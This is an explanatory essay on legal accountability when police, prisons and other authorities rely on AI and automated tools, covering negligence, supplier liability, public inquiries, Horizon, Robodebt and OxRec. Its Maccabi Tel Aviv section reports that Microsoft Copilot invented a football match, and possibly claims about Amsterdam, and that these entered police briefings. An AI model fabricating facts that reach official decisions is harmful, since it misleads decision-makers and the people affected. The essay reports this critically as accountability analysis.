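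A city isn't liable just because it employs the officer. In *White v. Washoe County*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada set out what a plaintiff must allege: the loss of a constitutional right, a policy, deliberate indifference to that right, and that the policy was the "moving force" behind the violation. An established custom or a failure to train officers can count as a policy. Killinger has useful evidence of a custom, because Jager testified that the department accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. Biometric Update reports that Jager may have made hundreds of arrests this way and that the department had no policy on the technology.

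Deliberate indifference will be harder to prove. Under *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), a plaintiff who alleges poor training must normally show that the city knew of a pattern of similar violations. Reno could argue that it had no warning because most of the people the casino identified really were banned. But an arrest without probable cause violates the Constitution even if the officer turns out to have the right person. If officers routinely arrested people on a match alone, Killinger's lawyers can argue that those arrests were the pattern. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD*, reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project are supporting Killinger.

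A written rule may protect a local government even when officers ignore it. Minnesota Lawyer (2023) reports that a man named Perryman sued Hennepin County, whose training manual prohibited using face recognition to positively identify someone. The judge rejected the claims for false arrest and failure to train. Such a ruling gives local governments a reason to write a good policy but less reason to check whether officers follow it.

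Settlements can go further than judgments. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes a suit that Robert Williams brought after Detroit police wrongly arrested him following a face search. He alleged that the city had no policy on the technology. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. This restriction addresses the weak corroboration that helped to defeat Porcha Woodruff's claim. Fargo, however, has asked a federal court to dismiss Angela Lipps's case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

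### What *Ewert* asks of a body that adopts a tool

In most of these cases, the software identified the wrong person. Even when a tool is applied to the right person and uses correct facts, it may be unclear whether its score is valid for someone like them. That was the problem in *Ewert*, the Canadian case about risk tools and Indigenous prisoners.

The prison service used five psychological and risk assessment tools on Jeffrey Ewert, including a checklist for psychopathy. Developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service must by statute "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The service argued that this duty covered facts such as criminal records but not test results. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, because a score is inaccurate information if the test doesn't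 measure what it is meant to measure.

It was enough for Ewert to show that the service had known of the doubts about the tools since 2000 and had not done adequate research. He didn't have to prove that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The court held that, to keep using the tools, the service had at least to investigate whether, and how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the answer, it might have to change the tools or stop using them.

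A good overall result can hide the problem. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 prisoners as high risk. Of these, 950 belong to the majority and 60% of them reoffend, while 50 belong to a minority and only 30% of them do. The overall rate is

(950 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3) ÷ 1,000 = 58.5%

The supplier could truthfully say that nearly 60% of high-risk prisoners reoffend, although that figure is twice the true rate for the minority. After *Ewert*, a Canadian prison service that buys such a tool should ask for results for each group it holds and investigate credible doubts about those results. It should also retest the tool when the supplier changes the model.

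The court declared that the service had breached its duty but didn't award Ewert damages. His constitutional claims failed, and in Canada breaching a statute doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. *Ewert* is therefore more useful for getting an authority to test a tool or stop using it than for getting compensation.

### Following an agent's advice

Where a duty of care exists, English courts judge professionals by the test in *Bolam* (1957). John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the treatment as proper, even if others disagree. The jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, meaning that the experts who defend it must have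 weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI.

In a hypothetical case, a probation officer supervises Mr B, a prisoner released on conditions. An AI agent reads his file and advises sending him back to prison because he missed three appointments. The officer agrees without opening the attendance record, but the probation office had cancelled two of those appointments. It is doubtful, for the reasons above, that English law imposes a duty of care towards Mr B. If it does, the officer might call colleagues to testify that everyone follows the agent's advice. That could satisfy *Bolam*, but under *Bolitho* they would also have to explain why it is sensible to follow the advice without checking the record.

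A court could begin by asking whether the officer had grounds to trust the agent. Few probation officers can test software, so they may reasonably rely on their employer to have tested the agent. If the employer bought it without seeing results from similar cases, the breach is probably the employer's. But an officer who knows that the agent has miscounted appointments before can't rely on the employer's approval in the same way. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), professionals could be negligent if, for example, they fail to test a tool, understand its limits or provide human oversight.

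Next, did the officer check the facts that mattered? Nobody can recheck a whole file, but this recommendation depended on three dates. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if a precaution would cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. English courts weigh similar things without the formula. Say the agent gets a decisive fact wrong in 2% of cases, each such error costs someone 30 days in prison, and checking takes 15 minutes. For 100 cases, the check takes 25 hours and, if it catches every error, prevents

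100 × 0.02 × 30 = 60 days

of wrongful imprisonment. That is 25 minutes of work for each day, so a practice of skipping the check would be hard to defend as logical.

Finally, it matters whether the officer could give a reason that holds up without the AI. "The agent advised it" fails this test, as does "he missed three appointments" once the record is corrected. "He missed one appointment and then threatened his former partner" might pass, if the officer had read the report of the threat. In Reno, without the match, Jager would have had little except a resemblance, and the identity documents were evidence against a match.

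Negligence law doesn't strictly require the officer to have had a good reason in mind. In *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council* (2000), a majority of the Court of Appeal let a council rely on *Bolam* even though it had not considered the reasoning that would have justified its choice. An officer who followed the agent blindly might therefore escape liability if a careful officer could properly have made the same decision. In judicial review, the lack of a reason can be enough to make the decision unlawful, because the person given the power to decide must exercise it.

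Officials can't avoid all these questions by refusing to use AI. According to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, thinks professionals may be negligent if they don't use AI when a competent colleague would have. If a cheap, well-tested tool reliably found alibi evidence in phone records, a police force that didn't use it might have to explain its decision.

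### Is a good trace enough?

Courts judge care by what people knew and did at the time, and a trace can be excellent evidence of both. If it shows that the probation officer opened Mr B's attendance record and corrected the agent's count, Mr B will struggle to prove that the officer was careless. Without a trace, the authority may have only the officer's memory of one case among hundreds.

Failing to keep records can also weaken an authority's case in court. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman who had lost some of his hearing could not prove how noisy his ships were, because his employer had breached its duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously in such a case. Later decisions have stressed that this isn't automatic, but a lawyer could use *Keefe* against an authority that breached a duty to keep an agent's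 logs.

Replays like those in Reed's case may also help with causation. If the agent advises prison in only 40 of 100 runs with the correct attendance record, it would probably have advised against prison given that record, and a probability is enough to prove that point in a civil case. Mr B must still show that the officer would have followed that advice.

The argument against relying on a trace is that recording care is not the same as taking it. The same log might show that the officer spent four seconds on the advice without opening anything, which would make it Mr B's best evidence. A perfect trace of each of Ewert's assessments would have shown staff correctly completing tests that nobody had adequately validated for Indigenous prisoners. In a claim for false imprisonment, a record of great care is no defence if the authority had no power to detain.

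An authority can use the record left by a chain of AI agents to show reasonable care when the dispute is about a fact or rule that a person checked. It needs test results from many cases to answer a claim that the tool predicts badly, and an official who can defend the agent's judgement to answer a claim that the agent gave a fact too much weight.

### Can the supplier be liable?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the group, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers accidental harm under private law. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that it leaves out the use of AI by public authorities. It is therefore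 more relevant to a company that sells software to a prison than to the prison. The statement isn't binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says judges have adopted earlier ones.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks existing English law can deal with most AI harm. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that an AI system can't itself be liable, so the claimant has to find a person or company that is. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

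A company that builds an agent for parole boards can easily foresee that an error may keep someone in prison. The company that supplies the agent's language model can more plausibly argue that it couldn't foresee this use. Both would say that an official made the decision and should have checked the advice. That defence is weaker if a company marketed its product as a way to avoid checking. Whether either company owes the prisoner a duty of care is still an open question.

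Proof would also be difficult. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that opacity makes it hard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) notes that when many organisations build and adapt a model, it can be unclear who is responsible for its output. That paper deliberately proposes no reforms, but the Commission plans a separate product liability project that will partly consider AI.

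A claimant suing under product liability law would not have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the company being sued to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causation is likely. An official's carelessness would not reduce the company's liability to the claimant.

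The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover loss of liberty. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so someone who developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a wrongful arrest could claim for the illness, and perhaps for wages lost because of it, but not for the days spent in a cell. Great Britain's older product liability law has a similar gap, and it is unclear whether it covers software at all.

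The European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to compensate anyone detained in breach of its rules. The authority can then try to recover the money from its supplier, but whether it succeeds will depend on the terms of their contract.

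## What can a public inquiry demand?

A public inquiry usually publishes its findings, whereas a claim for damages often ends in a settlement, and the public may never learn what went wrong. In the UK, ministers can set up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 when events have caused, or might cause, public concern. People harmed by a faulty tool can campaign for an inquiry but have no right to one.

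### Powers and limits

Section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005 lets an inquiry's chair order people to give evidence and hand over documents, which include information recorded in any form. That would cover an AI system's prompts, logs and test results. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and so is deliberately destroying relevant evidence. In 2023 the Cabinet Office refused to give the Covid-19 inquiry some of Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages because it considered them irrelevant. The High Court held that the inquiry could demand the messages and decide for itself which were relevant.

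An inquiry can therefore ask for much more than a defendant can. In the earlier example, the man contesting an alert from his electronic tag had to describe a fault before he could see the error logs. An inquiry could ask for all the company's error logs. A supplier can't refuse just because the material is a trade secret, though the chair can restrict who sees it. Witnesses can still keep their lawyers' advice confidential and decline to incriminate themselves, as they could in a civil court.

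Under section 2, an inquiry can't rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It can't convict anyone or award damages, but it may find that a prison ignored warnings about a risk tool, even if readers will infer that the prison was negligent.

The powers are also hard to use against people abroad. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, some employees of the French company that made the cladding panels refused to testify to the inquiry, citing a French law that restricts giving information to foreign proceedings. An inquiry might have similar trouble with engineers at an American AI company. It could instead demand documents from the British authority that bought the system, because section 21 covers documents a person has a right to possess as well as those they already hold. If a police force's contract entitles it to the logs, the chair can order the force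 to produce them, even if they are stored abroad.

An order also works only if the chair knows roughly what to ask for. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 people, is meant to address this. As introduced in September 2025, it would create a duty of candour, requiring public authorities and officials to tell an inquiry what they know without waiting to be asked. Breaking the duty deliberately or recklessly would be a crime, and some private companies with public responsibilities would have the same duty. In January 2026 the government postponed the next Commons debate on the Bill after bereaved families and MPs objected to an amendment about the intelligence services.

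Other official investigations have different powers:

| | UK statutory inquiry | Australian royal commission | House of Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A minister | The government | The committee's own MPs |
| If a witness refuses to cooperate | The witness may commit a crime, and the High Court can enforce the order. | The witness may commit a crime. | The House can find the witness in contempt but rarely does more. |
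| Answers that might incriminate the witness | The witness can refuse to give them. | The witness must usually give them, but courts generally can't use them against the witness. | Parliamentary privilege generally keeps them out of court. |

The Australian rule on self-incrimination is useful when the people who understand a system best are also the most likely suspects. A Commons committee has the weakest powers in practice. After the political campaigner Dominic Cummings refused to appear before one, the House formally admonished him in 2019 but took no further action. But a committee can start work within days, without a minister's permission.

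### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches regularly counted their cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If Horizon showed more than they had, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference.

A bug could create a shortfall without any money going missing. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze as she recorded its arrival, and Horizon counted the delivery again each time she pressed Enter. It recorded four deliveries, so the apparent shortfall was

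4 × £8,000 − £8,000 = £24,000

Anyone who trusted the software would have concluded that £24,000 was missing, although it had never existed.

Prosecutors across the UK took more than 900 people to court over such shortfalls, and the Post Office itself brought most of the cases. It used Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. The courts' presumption that computers work correctly made this easier. Some defendants went to prison, including Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey and was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in 2010.

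Sub-postmasters had complained about false figures almost from the start. In 2016 a group of them, eventually about 555, began a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. The judge, Peter Fraser, gave two main rulings in 2019. In the first, he held that the Post Office owed sub-postmasters a duty of good faith and that they were not automatically liable for every shortfall. In the second, he found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

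Much of the best evidence came from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing and had called a "red herring". With the log, the claimants' expert could show which faults engineers had found and when. The case settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

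*Bates* established that the software was unreliable, but not who had known this while prosecutions continued. Asian Trader reports that the government set up an inquiry without legal powers in September 2020 and made it statutory in June 2021. The inquiry sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* by Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents some of the victims.

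The inquiry struggled to get those documents even with legal powers. In July 2023 the chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, had to postpone evidence from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer and expert witness in Misra's trial, because the Post Office had produced thousands of documents late. Williams announced that later requests to the Post Office would carry the threat of criminal penalties. Jenkins asked him to seek an assurance that prosecutors would not use his evidence against him. Williams declined, and Jenkins testified in 2024.

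In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. Williams was also satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams had assumed that the version now in branches was much more reliable, but evidence from Fujitsu and current sub-postmasters raised doubts about that.

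The first volume mainly covers the harm and the compensation. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the harm Horizon caused them. He made 19 recommendations, including a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public authorities, so that victims of another faulty system would not have to wait for someone to design a scheme.

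The Post Office inquiry has not yet published its account of who was responsible. Sir Wyn Williams wrote in July that five further volumes would come out together and were "some months away" from being ready (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The law requires him to warn people he plans to criticise and consider their replies. He had sent the warnings for the second and third volumes but not for the last three. The blog Post Office Scandal pointed out that more victims were likely to die before the report appeared and that any prosecutions were a long way off (*Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026). The police are running their own investigation and were focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

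### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed money back from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the scheme assumes that she earned

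A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Say a claimant may earn A$100 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The scheme then calculates an overpayment of

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

although she owes nothing. To disprove the debt, she may have to find payslips from years ago.

By the time the royal commission began in 2022, the government had already accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and had agreed to repay or cancel debts of about A$1.7 billion. The commission showed what officials had known, which people who received debt notices could not have discovered themselves. It obtained legal advice from 2014 in which a department's own lawyers warned that the plan didn't fit the law. In 2018 an outside law firm also raised serious doubts, and the department left that advice in draft.

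In its July 2023 report, the commission recommended that the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions be available for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how such systems work and give people a clear way to seek review. The government accepted this in principle. Publishing the rules would probably have been enough to expose Robodebt's flaw, since anyone who saw the averaging rule could have found the flaw with an example like the one above. Published rules reveal less about a face matcher, which experts would need to test.

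### OxRec

The Dutch probation services have used a score called OxRec, which estimates the risk of reoffending, when advising courts and prisons. Researchers at Oxford University developed it from the records of Swedish prisoners and published the formula. But when the Dutch justice inspectorate examined its use in 2026, it reportedly found that the services had swapped the formulas for people inside and outside prison, and that about a fifth of the scores were wrong.

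An invented example shows how such a swap could matter. Models of this kind often calculate

risk = 1 − Sʳ

where S is the share of average people in a group who don't reoffend within two years, and r is how risky this person's record makes them compared with the average. Say S is 0.80 for people leaving prison and 0.88 for people on probation in the community. Someone on probation with r = 1.5 has a risk of 1 − 0.88¹·⁵, or about 17%. With the prison formula, the figure becomes 1 − 0.80¹·⁵, or about 28%. Every fact about the person is correct, and a probation officer would have no obvious reason to question either number.

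This kind of mistake is in the services' own copy of the formula, so reading the published research would not reveal it. To find it, an outsider would need the inputs and scores from a few real cases, and could then repeat the calculation by hand. The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* made the same point about DNA software.

The Dutch review also shows the value of a standing inspectorate, which can examine a tool without waiting for a national scandal. Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon for about 20 years before a statutory inquiry could compel anyone to explain it.

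### The match that never took place

In October 2025 Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a football match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. A police report to the group on 24 October cited the club's most recent match in the UK, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

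Nobody lost their liberty because of the ban, but police could use the same software when preparing intelligence for an arrest. It took more than one investigation to find out where the match came from, and the force's account changed along the way:

| Date | Account of the source |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search. |
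| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that an officer used Google after failing to find the answer in the national football system, and adds, "We do not use AI." |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to the committee that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. |
| 14 January | The chief inspector of constabulary publishes an interviewee's description of the match as "an AI hallucination". |
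| 15 January | Guildford identifies who used Copilot, and when. |

The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the January denial. Guildford (2026) wrote in his letter of 15 January that the force's Intelligence Manager had used Copilot on 5 September to research when Maccabi last played in the UK. The football officer had also searched Google, but the earlier explanation left out the Copilot search, which was the one that mattered. The manager emailed its result on 5 September to the commander planning the operation. The result went into the commander's plan, and the manager repeated it to senior officers on 17 September.

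That same day, a local ethics panel asked the force how it would handle access to Copilot and whether officers would get training. An assistant chief constable replied that a policy already covered who could use Copilot and for what, according to minutes read by the JC, a Jewish newspaper. The MPs later saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot in this operation was unauthorised.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled the committee, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he testified in January. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Guildford has since retired.

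*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on 20 interviews and about 200 documents. This gave the inspectorate an advantage over the MPs, who mostly questioned senior officers together and in public. Guildford told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee contradicted him. An investigation that hears only from the head of an organisation may get an honest but wrong answer, because the head may not know what happened.

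The committee also had trouble getting documents. Its first request included the full risk assessment, which the force did not supply. In January an MP asked why the committee was only now hearing of intelligence from September that some local people planned to arm themselves against Maccabi fans. Guildford replied that the MPs had not asked for that detail before, which is the kind of answer the duty of candour is meant to prevent.

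The invented match does not appear to have caused the ban. The Safety Advisory Group made its decision on 16 October, and Cooke found that the police briefings before then had not mentioned West Ham. When Copilot produced the match in September, the force was still planning to admit the away fans. An assistant chief constable told the MPs that this showed the search was a mistake, not an attempt to build a case. However, when the group reconsidered the ban on 24 October, the information it had included the false match.

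Copilot's other contribution may have been more important, because it concerned the main argument for the ban, that Maccabi fans had behaved exceptionally badly in Amsterdam in 2024. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. A police letter of 10 October, before the decision, also included some information from an AI search. The committee didn't specify which claims came from AI, but the letter alleged that people "were thrown into the river". The force's later report blamed Maccabi fans for this. The Dutch police told Cooke that the person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

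Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims, so better software would not have been enough.

The IOPC (2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a staff member. It is looking at an allegation that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has made no findings yet, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

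An inquiry may never be able to answer some questions. An officer took handwritten notes of an unrecorded video call with the Dutch police on 1 October, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Cooke therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said, which also makes it harder to tell their information from Copilot's. Guildford described the purpose of the Copilot search but did not quote the question or the reply. Asking Copilot the same question now would not show what the Intelligence Manager read in September 2025.

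### What to keep for an inquiry years later

An inquiry may begin long after the events it examines. Horizon reached its first branches in 1999, and the inquiry gained its legal powers 22 years later. Logs kept only for the EU's six-month minimum for AI systems could have been deleted before most sub-postmasters had met one another.

These are the records an inquiry into an AI system would most need:

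| Record | What an inquiry could learn from it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each model version, with its settings and instructions | Whether the system made the same mistake in other cases | The behaviour of a model that the supplier has withdrawn and deleted |
| Traces and staff conversations with AI tools | Who asked what, and which answer reached the decision-maker | The original question and answer |
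| Error reports and records of fixes | When engineers found a fault, and whom they told | Reliable proof of what the supplier knew at the time |
| Complaints, including rejected ones | Whether people in different places reported the same fault | A pattern that nobody could see from one complaint |
| Contracts, test results and approvals | Who had to test the system, and who could demand its logs | A clear account of who accepted which risk |

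Horizon shows why complaints belong on the list. Many sub-postmasters recall that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having problems. Someone with all the call records could have checked that claim at once.

The contract affects how much evidence exists. Fujitsu held detailed records of what happened in each branch, but its contract limited how many requests for them the Post Office could make each year before paying more, so investigators had a financial reason not to ask. A police force buying an AI system could agree in advance that it can retrieve every log without charge, and that the supplier will deposit a copy of the model with an independent body before withdrawing it.

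Storage is a weak excuse for deleting traces. If each trace takes up a megabyte and an authority makes 10,000 decisions a year, 20 years of traces come to

1 MB × 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 MB

or about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A large model takes more space, but the authority needs only one copy of each version.

Privacy is a better objection to keeping the traces. They would contain criminal records, medical details and information about people who were never suspects, and a leak could do great harm. Data protection law in the UK and the EU also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. An authority could move old traces to an archive that its ordinary staff can't search, and open it only for a court, an inspectorate or an inquiry. It could keep error reports, contracts and model versions for much longer, since most of them needn't identify anyone affected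 by a decision.

Even a good archive will be missing some things. If an official never wrote down why they accepted a recommendation, an inquiry will have to rely on their memory, which may be poor after ten years. If nobody tested a tool on a particular group while it was in use, researchers can test a saved copy later, but they can't find out what the authority would have done if it had known the result.

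An organisation should stop deleting records when someone makes a credible complaint, because the people with most to lose may have years to destroy evidence before a minister announces an inquiry. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office heard that someone had told staff to shred the minutes of a meeting about problems with Horizon. He warned in writing that destroying them could be a crime. The Post Office gave up legal confidentiality for the inquiry, and his warning is now among the published evidence.
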